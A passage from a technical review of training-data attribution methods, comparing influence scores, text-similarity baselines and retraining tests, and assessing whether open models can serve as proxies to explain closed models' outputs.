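Each selection favoured the target's own format, but about 97% of the examples selected for MMLU were in some other format. The shift was clearer in answer length, with long answers making up 68% of the pool but only about 14% of the MMLU selection.

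Kim and colleagues suggest correcting for format by giving every example in the pool the same answer format, or by learning to give less weight to the parameters that encode style, but they tested neither. They also acknowledge that training on examples in the target's format often improves benchmark scores, so a preference for format isn't necessarily an error.

The study didn't compare scores between models. But all eight models had the same preference for format, which would probably make any two models' scores agree more.

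### Recovering removed grammar and facts

Sindlinger and colleagues tested validity more directly. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences containing a particular grammatical phenomenon or fact. If the full model preferred the correct sentence in a test pair and the filtered model didn't, they treated the removed sentences as the source of that ability. They checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences came from the removed set.

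The ranking used an influence contrast, which is a training sentence's influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect one. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" share most of their words, so the subtraction cancels much of the influence that comes from those words.

The study compared three methods. GradSim is the cosine similarity between compressed gradients. TrackStar also corrects for directions in which many gradients are large. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the final re-estimation of the curvature. The table gives the share of removed sentences in the top ten for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

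| Phenomenon | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("himself") | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Words that need a negation or question ("anymore") | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 37% | 15% | 50% |

For facts, such as which country a city is the capital of, TrackStar had the best rate, at 35%, or 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. The sentences removed for all the facts together made up about 1% of either corpus, so even 26% is far above chance.

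BM25 recovered the reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on the "Which girls ran?" questions. It did worse on everything else, but on facts the contrast puts it at a disadvantage. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France", so sentences that also mention Paris don't score higher. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

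The effect of scale depended on the phenomenon. The next table shows how many target sentences appeared in K-FAC's top-ten lists over a wider set of queries, including ones the filtered model also got right. The counts for "anymore" are low because that test had 100 sentence pairs instead of 1,000.

| Phenomenon | 68 million tokens | 130 million | 1.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
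| Reflexives | 7,279 | 7,361 | 5,019 | 4,448 |
| "Anymore" and similar words | 233 | 216 | 326 | 310 |
| "There are few cars" | 6,666 | 7,560 | 7,575 | 7,722 |
| "Which girls ran?" | 3,187 | 4,086 | 4,302 | 4,197 |

Only reflexives show a large fall. The larger models' lists instead contained more sentences with related grammar, such as "The boy hurt his knee". This fits the earlier finding that small models' top passages depend more on shared tokens, although the 5.6-billion-token models had more data as well as more parameters.

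Most of the recovered sentences also repeated the query's key word. At 5.6 billion tokens, the share was 96% for reflexives and 79% for words like "anymore". For a query about "himself", the methods therefore found sentences with "himself" but seldom sentences with "themselves". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both.

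A method can have low recovery without having failed, because the full and filtered models saw their data in different orders and could differ by chance. In the 5.6-billion-token test, the filtered model lost 52 facts and gained 30 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers, but if many were random, a similar number of the losses may have been random too. The removed sentences would then be the wrong target for the queries about those facts. The study used only one seed per model, which isn't enough to separate these explanations.

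### Influence beyond shared words

Wording can be a real cause of influence. A model that repeats a sentence from a medical leaflet word for word may well have learned it from that leaflet. In that case, keyword search would correctly rank the leaflet first, and a method that ignored wording would miss it.

*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with EK-FAC on six language models, using 100 prompts and 100,000 documents. For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. With the gradient dot product instead of EK-FAC, the overlap was only 1%. If EK-FAC is the more accurate method, as the theory suggests, its higher overlap with BM25 is some evidence that shared wording is part of real influence and not just an error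 in crude scores.

But most of the influential documents did not closely match the query's words. Only 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 were in BM25's top 1,000. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, BM25's ordering of two documents predicted a gradient method's ordering with at most 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Retraining provides stronger evidence. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five small language models with different initial weights on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained it and used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then retrained each model without those 60,000, keeping the same initial weights and data order.

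Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every phenomenon and model, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25. The influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the queries than the random ones did, but they met the structural conditions for the phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the rate.

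The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing the sentences that influenced a phenomenon reduced accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the removed sentences were chosen for another phenomenon. This is good evidence that influence scores capture more than word overlap, at least for large groups of sentences. The largest drops were mostly for phenomena the models had barely learned, so some of the effect may come from fragile learned patterns rather than learned grammar.

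### Removing text similarity before comparing models

These results suggest a test of how much two models' agreement depends on the text alone. An analyst scores the same answer under models A and B and computes each document's text similarity to the query, T, with BM25. The analyst then regresses each model's influence scores on T and correlates the two sets of residuals.

If all three sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, model A's remainder is its score minus r_AT × T, where r_AT is the correlation between A's scores and T. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r_AT². The covariance between the two models' remainders is r_AB − r_AT r_BT, so their correlation is

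(r_AB − r_AT r_BT) / √((1 − r_AT²)(1 − r_BT²))

The product r_AT r_BT is the agreement the models would have if their scores had only text similarity in common. The table shows how the result changes for an original agreement of 0.50.

| Each model's correlation with text similarity | Agreement on the remainder |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.02 |

The fit should include answer format and document length as well as BM25, which would miss the similarity between answers labelled A–D and answers labelled 1–4. Baselines that measure similarity of meaning are less suitable because they could remove the content the test is meant to detect. If the relationship isn't linear, the analyst can instead compare the models' scores within groups of documents that have the same format and similar BM25 scores.

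Agreement can be low after the effect of wording is removed because the models have different influences or because the scores are noisy. Suppose that 36% of the variance in each model's scores comes from wording, 14% from other influences that are identical in both models, and 50% from unrelated noise. Agreement is 0.50 before the effect of wording is removed and 0.14/0.64, or 0.22, afterward, even though the two models share every real influence. Running the same test on two seeds of one model would show how much noise to expect.

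A high result could still come from shared errors. The analyst could check for these by retraining without the documents that have the highest remainders. The test also discards any real influence that comes from wording, so it measures only the agreement beyond the text baseline.

No published study appears to have run this test. Anders and colleagues compared influence with BM25 separately for each model, using that model's own responses. Dai and colleagues already have most of the data for this test, namely BM25 scores and influence scores for the same sentences under five models that differ only in their initial weights.

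Their examples suggest that the five models agree to some extent. For three of the phenomena, they print a sentence that is among the 60,000 most influential under all five models. If the five lists were unrelated, we would expect only about 0.02 such sentences per phenomenon. Correlating the models' scores before and after removing the effect of text similarity would show how much of this agreement comes from shared words, and would require no further training.

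## What an open model's scores can show about a closed model

Outsiders can't retrain a closed model on changed data, but they can change its prompt, and some developers let them fine-tune it. Prompting and fine-tuning experiments give the most direct evidence on whether an open model can be used to explain a closed one, but they don't measure the influence of pretraining documents.

### Removing sentences from a prompt

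*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026), a study from Meta, compared eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 questions, the researchers recorded each model's log-odds for "true" over "false". They then removed each sentence from the prompt separately and recorded how far the log-odds moved. Measuring this leave-one-out effect for prompts takes one extra query per sentence and no training.

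They ran five of the models themselves and used the other six through online services. Three of those six were Llama models with public weights, so only half of the 30 pairs labelled open-to-closed involve a GPT or Gemini model. They left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those services don't return probabilities.

Over the 30 pairs, the median r² (the squared correlation) was 0.669 for the log-odds and 0.404 for the effects of removing a sentence. As ordinary correlations, these are about 0.82 and 0.64. The gap between them depends heavily on which questions the comparison includes:

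| Questions included | r² for predictions | r² for effects of removing a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Both models correct | 0.881 | 0.531 |
| Both correct, answer is "true" | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| Both correct, answer is "false" | 0.150 | 0.489 |

When both models answer correctly, agreement rises on both measures and the gap widens. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap reverses, because most of the agreement on predictions is agreement about the answer. Suppose that half the questions have the answer "true", that two models' log-odds average 3 on those and −3 on the rest, and that all other variation is random with a standard deviation of 1. The log-odds would have a correlation of 0.9, or an r² of 0.81, even though the models agree only on the answer. The effect of removing a sentence is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the difference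 in average log-odds between the two groups of questions cancels out.

Requiring both models to be right also restricts the log-odds to one sign, which probably lowers the prediction figures further. Even so, the first row of the table overstates how much better open models are at predicting a closed model's answers than at finding the sentences behind those answers.

Models agree on effects partly for reasons unrelated to what a sentence says. For example, removing the question moves most models away from their original answer. When Chlenski and colleagues compared only sentences from the passages, the median agreement between open and closed models was still 0.365. Shuffling the effects among comparable sentences reduced agreement across all pairs of models to about 0.02. Measurement noise was small, since two runs of the experiment on GPT-4o gave effects that correlated at 0.953.

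Agreement was much lower for smaller changes. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered the open-to-closed median to 0.130. Agreement was also low on the effect of rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions to a model) on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, r² was 0.840 for the log-odds under the new instructions, but 0.095 for the change in log-odds that the new instructions caused.

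An open model's results can indicate when its explanation is likely to apply to a closed model. On the one-third of BoolQ questions where Qwen 2.5-14B relied most on a single passage sentence, the same sentence was most influential for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the remaining questions. In the first group, picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched GPT-4o 63% of the time, and picking at random would have matched it 29% of the time.

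The open model was a poor guide to mistakes that it didn't make itself. Within the same favourable third, Qwen and the hosted models had the same top sentence 66% to 80% of the time when both gave the same wrong answer, but 40% to 49% of the time when only the hosted model was wrong. An auditor investigating dangerous medical advice is usually investigating a mistake, so these figures may matter more than the averages.

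All these results concern text in the prompt, so they apply to training data only by analogy. Both models received the same prompt, whereas a closed model may never have seen a document that an open model trained on. Removing a sentence from the prompt also doesn't change the weights, while removing a document from the training data changes the course of training. Two models that often disagree about a passage in their prompt will probably disagree at least as much about their training documents, but the experiment doesn't test this.

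### Choosing a proxy by its behaviour

An auditor might choose the open model whose answers are closest to the closed model's. This would have worked well on BoolQ, where pairs of models that agreed more on answers also tended to agree more on sentence effects (rank correlation 0.94 across all 55 pairs).

How closely a proxy matches a model's behavior was a less reliable guide to attribution quality for AI agents. Liu and colleagues, whose agent-auditing experiment used small open models to trace GPT-4.1's actions, also tested proxies on actions by Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. They measured how closely each proxy's choice of action matched the recorded one, and how highly the proxy ranked the earlier step that human-checked annotations gave as the action's source. Proxies that matched the actions more closely didn't consistently rank the correct sources higher. Two Granite models matched the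 recorded actions much less closely than Qwen3.5-9B itself did, yet ranked the correct source steps higher.

These results differ partly because the experiments used different standards. Chlenski and colleagues compared a proxy with effects they had measured on the target, while Liu and colleagues compared one with the steps a careful reader would choose from the visible record. A proxy can do well on Liu and colleagues' test without relying on the same text as the acting model.

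### Scoring data through a fine-tuning service

Daunce, the method that Pan and colleagues applied to OpenAI models, does trace a closed model's outputs to training examples. It makes many slightly different copies of the model and checks whether the losses on a training example and on the query rise and fall together. Here is an invented case with four copies:

| Copy | Loss on the training example | Loss on the query |
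|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The average losses are 1.5 and 0.8. To get the covariance, the auditor multiplies each copy's two deviations from these averages, adds the products and divides by one less than the number of copies, which gives 0.36/3, or 0.12. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.98. Pan and colleagues used the correlation, which stops examples with unusually variable losses from dominating the ranking.

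The covariance is related to the influence function because a small shift in the weights, Δ, changes the loss on example z by about ∇L(z)ᵀΔ and the loss on query q by about ∇L(q)ᵀΔ. Over many copies, the covariance of the two losses is therefore about

∇L(q)ᵀ C ∇L(z)

where C records how the weight shifts vary together. With suitable random changes to the training objective, the weights vary a lot along flat directions and little along steep ones, so C is approximately H⁻¹ divided by the number of training examples. The expression is then the influence function multiplied by a constant. Part of the change to the objective requires gradients, which OpenAI's service doesn't provide, so Pan and colleagues dropped that part and varied only the data.

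For the poisoning test described earlier, the researchers made 50 copies of each fine-tuned model and fine-tuned each copy further on 512 of the same 5,000 questions. Each question was therefore included in the further fine-tuning of only about five copies. The researchers calculated the losses from the probabilities that the service returned.

Fifty copies are too few for precise scores. The correlation between two unrelated losses would typically differ from zero by about 0.14. If these errors are independent, the highest of 5,000 such correlations would be about 0.5 by chance. The scores are still accurate enough to find a large group of similar poisoned examples, but not to establish which of them mattered most.

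Those 5,000 questions are the only data that Pan and colleagues scored on the OpenAI models. To score pretraining documents, an auditor would need copies that differ in their pretraining data, which only the developer can make. Pan and colleagues' copies differ only in which fine-tuning questions they repeated. If a service reported losses on any text, an auditor could calculate the same covariance for a Wikipedia article, but the result would reflect how further training on those questions affects the article and the query. It could be high even for an article the model had never seen.

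### Four premises about the closed model

For pretraining data, then, an outsider has to reason from open models. Suppose that a medical leaflet has the highest influence score for a piece of dangerous advice in an open model. An auditor concludes that the leaflet also influenced a closed model that gives the same advice. This conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The leaflet would still score highly if someone retrained the open model with a new seed.
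2. It would still score highly in a model of the closed model's size and architecture.
3. The closed model trained on the same or similar text in similar proportions.
4. The closed model's later training did not override the leaflet's effect.

The conclusion can be much less certain than any one premise. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 41% chance that all of them are true.

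An auditor with enough compute can test stability across seeds, and can partly test transfer across sizes and architectures by using several open models. The image-classifier tests showed that transfer can be poor when the architectures don't match, even if the proxy imitates the target. The premises about data and later training concern the closed model's own history, so tests on open models can't establish them.

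Zhang and colleagues argue that lacking the training data hinders attribution more than lacking access to the model. They leave cases where the data is missing to membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model trained on particular data. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a test for a whole dataset, using only a fine-tuning service and the model's most likely outputs. The dataset's owner compares how the model changes when fine-tuned on the suspect data with how it changes when fine-tuned on data it can't have seen.

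A clear difference suggests that the model had already been trained on the suspect data, if the comparison data is similar in style and subject. The developer can hide the difference by randomising outputs or limiting fine-tuning. The test covers the dataset as a whole, so a positive result wouldn't show how much of it was used in training or how often.

Proportions matter because each repetition of the same information has less effect than the last. Suppose a model's loss on a query is 1/(1 + n) after it has trained on n documents containing the answer. If the open model saw one such document, removing it raises the loss from 0.5 to 1. If the closed model saw nine, removing one raises the loss from 0.100 to 0.111. The same document has about 45 times as much influence in the open model, even though both models learn in the same way.

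Later training can change behaviour quickly. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, a single pass over bad-advice examples made harmful answers common in OLMo 3 7B, where they had been very rare. Effects can also fade. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* found that rewriting the examples predicted to encourage a behaviour often changed a model strongly early in fine-tuning but less later on.

Scores computed on an open model before its later training may therefore show an influence that training data no longer has on a finished closed chatbot. The risk is probably greater for behaviour, such as whether a chatbot gives medical advice at all, than for facts about a particular drug, because developers use later training largely to shape behaviour.

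### How single runs hide a shared pattern

Scores from single runs can barely agree even when two training recipes depend on much the same documents. Suppose that averaging influence scores over very many runs of an open recipe and a closed one gives two lists with a correlation of 0.6. Suppose also that the single-run reliability, the correlation between scores from two seeds of the same recipe, is 0.25 for each. The expected correlation between one open run and one closed run is

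0.6 × √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.15

This calculation reverses the correction for unreliable scores used in the 7B and 35B comparison. It assumes that the variation specific to each run is unrelated between the two models. If the scores are also normally distributed, about 2.6% of the documents in the open model's top 1% would be in the closed model's top 1%, compared with 1% by chance.

An auditor can average over open runs but has access to only one closed model. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the open average, which leads to these expected correlations:

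| Open runs averaged | Correlation with one closed run | Correlation with the average of many closed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Which column applies depends on why reliability is low. If the variation between seeds is only estimation error, each document has the same true effect in every closed run, and the last column applies. If documents have different true effects in different runs, the middle column applies, and more computation on open models cannot raise the correlation above 0.30. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor would have to replay some of the open runs without particular documents, as well as measure reliability.

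### Claims about documents, sources and mechanisms

Some claims about a closed model require much less information about its training than others.

| Claim about the closed model | What the auditor must know about its training data | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| This leaflet caused the dangerous advice | It contained the leaflet and few equivalent documents | The leaflet's effect may differ between runs |
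| Patient forums shaped its medical answers more than journals did | Roughly how much of each it contained | The scores may favour all text from one source |
| Training on narrow bad advice can make it harmful more generally | Whether it contained such advice, if the claim is about past training | The mechanism may change with model size |

A claim about one document depends on all four premises. Evidence from the closed model may be more useful than a proxy's score. For example, if the closed model repeats an unusual mistake that appears in only one leaflet, that is good evidence that it trained on the leaflet or a copy.

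Claims about sources are safer than claims about individual documents because differences between documents average out. The 7B and 35B models, for example, depended on similar sources even though their document scores barely correlated. But those two models were trained on the same data. A closed model trained on ten times as much medical journal text as an open model could depend on journals more than forums, even if the open model did the opposite.

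Training data can affect models in similar ways even when the models' influence rankings differ. Every model that Paulo and colleagues tested, from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, gave harmful answers after training on the same bad advice. There was also broad agreement across the models about which examples were harmful, although the most influential examples differed. An auditor could therefore expect another model to give harmful answers after training on such data, without knowing which examples would matter most. If that model's developer offers fine-tuning, the auditor could test the prediction directly.

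A difference in size still limits what an open model's scores can show about a closed model. Grosse and colleagues found that influence became more abstract as models grew, so the main mechanism in a small open model may be a minor one in a much larger closed model.

### Arguments for and against using proxies

The scores of small ImageNet networks predicted a target's response to changed data almost as well as the target's own scores did, which is the best argument for using proxies. Closed language models probably also share much of their architecture and public training text with open ones, so there is little reason to expect them to respond to data completely differently.

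On the third of BoolQ questions where Qwen 2.5-14B relied most on one sentence, its top sentence matched each hosted model's 76% to 86% of the time. Two hosted models matched each other 78% of the time on the same questions, so Qwen predicted a hosted model's top sentence about as well as another hosted model did.

Proxy scores can also be useful without being accurate for every document. If they narrow a million documents to a few hundred, researchers can test those by retraining open models.

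The main argument against using an open model as a proxy is that an outsider can't discover when its scores are wrong about a closed model's pretraining. An outsider can check with one query whether removing a sentence from a prompt changes the answer, but only the developer can run the equivalent test on a pretraining document. The evidence that scores transfer also comes mostly from models trained on the same data, and an auditor can't assume that a closed model was trained on the same data as the proxy.

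An open model's scores are even less informative for the answers auditors usually investigate, because those answers are strange or harmful and the open model may never give them. If it doesn't, its influence scores show which documents would make the answer more likely in the open model, not why the closed model gave it. The poor match on mistakes that only the hosted model made suggests that this problem is serious.

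The argument against using open models as proxies for a closed model seems weaker for sources and mechanisms than for individual documents, where run-specific effects and unknown training data matter most. It is especially weak when several open model families give the same result for a source or mechanism.

### Retraining several model families

Retraining open models with and without the suspect data measures the data's effect directly instead of estimating it. Repeating this across several model families also shows how much the effect varies, which gives an idea of what to expect from an untested family.

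Suppose researchers train five open model families with and without posts from patient forums, using several seeds for each. Removing the posts lowers the rate of dangerous advice by 6, 8, 5, 9 and 7 percentage points. If m is the average effect, s the standard deviation between families and k the number of families, a 95% prediction interval for a new family is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

With five families, t is 2.78. The average effect is 7 points, and the interval runs from about 2 to 12. If the reductions had been 6, 15, −2, 12 and 4 points, the average would still be 7, but the interval would run from −13 to 27. The researchers could not then predict whether removing the posts from a new family's data would help or harm.

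The calculation assumes that the closed model is a random draw from the same population as the open families. That assumption is doubtful if the closed model is far larger or was trained on a very different mix of data. Training several sizes within each family would at least show whether the effect changes steadily with size.

Retraining can also show that a model doesn't need the data. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences containing words such as "anymore", accuracy in one comparison fell from 73.1% to 67.7%. For island effects (limits on how speakers can form questions), accuracy was 57.7% both with and without the relevant sentences. However, that is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had little ability that removing the sentences could reduce.

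These experiments take a lot of compute. Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check their attributions by retraining, even though their models were small. Training existing models further on known documents takes less compute. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) continued pretraining nine open models on FakeWiki, a corpus prepared for the test, so they knew which article supported each answer. The best text-search method placed the right article in its top ten 37.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for a ranking model trained for the task.

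The same set-up could test whether influence scores from one model family find the right articles for another. This test would probably be easier than the real problem, because a model is likely to retain more from recently added articles than from documents used early in pretraining.

### Controls for a proxy study

A study that uses an open model to explain a closed one should report:

- The agreement between several seeds of the open model on the same documents and queries.
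- Scores for the same answer under every open model, and how likely each model is to give that answer.
- Results from more than one type of attribution method, as *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* recommends.
- The agreement that remains after removing the effects of wording, answer format and document length.
- The agreement expected by chance, estimated by shuffling scores among documents of the same source and length, and the highest agreement possible given the noise in repeated scoring.
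- The overlap between the top documents as well as the correlation over all of them, for each query separately.
- A retraining test that compares removing high-scoring documents with removing random ones and ones chosen by a simpler method. Paulo and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, for this purpose. Removing the career examples it rated most harmful didn't significantly change the rate of harmful answers, whereas removing the most influential ones did lower it.
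- Any evidence that the closed model trained on the documents, including how common they and their near-copies were.
- Scores from the open model both before and after its later training.
- The closed model's version and the date of each query. In the BoolQ experiment, Gemini gave identical outputs in five repeated runs, but the sentence effects correlated at only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier.

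Researchers could test the whole chain of reasoning by treating a fully open model as if it were closed. One team would withhold the model's weights, design and training data. A second team would use other open models as proxies to predict how removing certain sources or documents would change the model's answers. The first team would then retrain the model without that data to check the predictions. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on small models, but they trained the proxies on the target's full training set. Withholding that data would show how much accuracy an auditor loses by having to guess what it contains.
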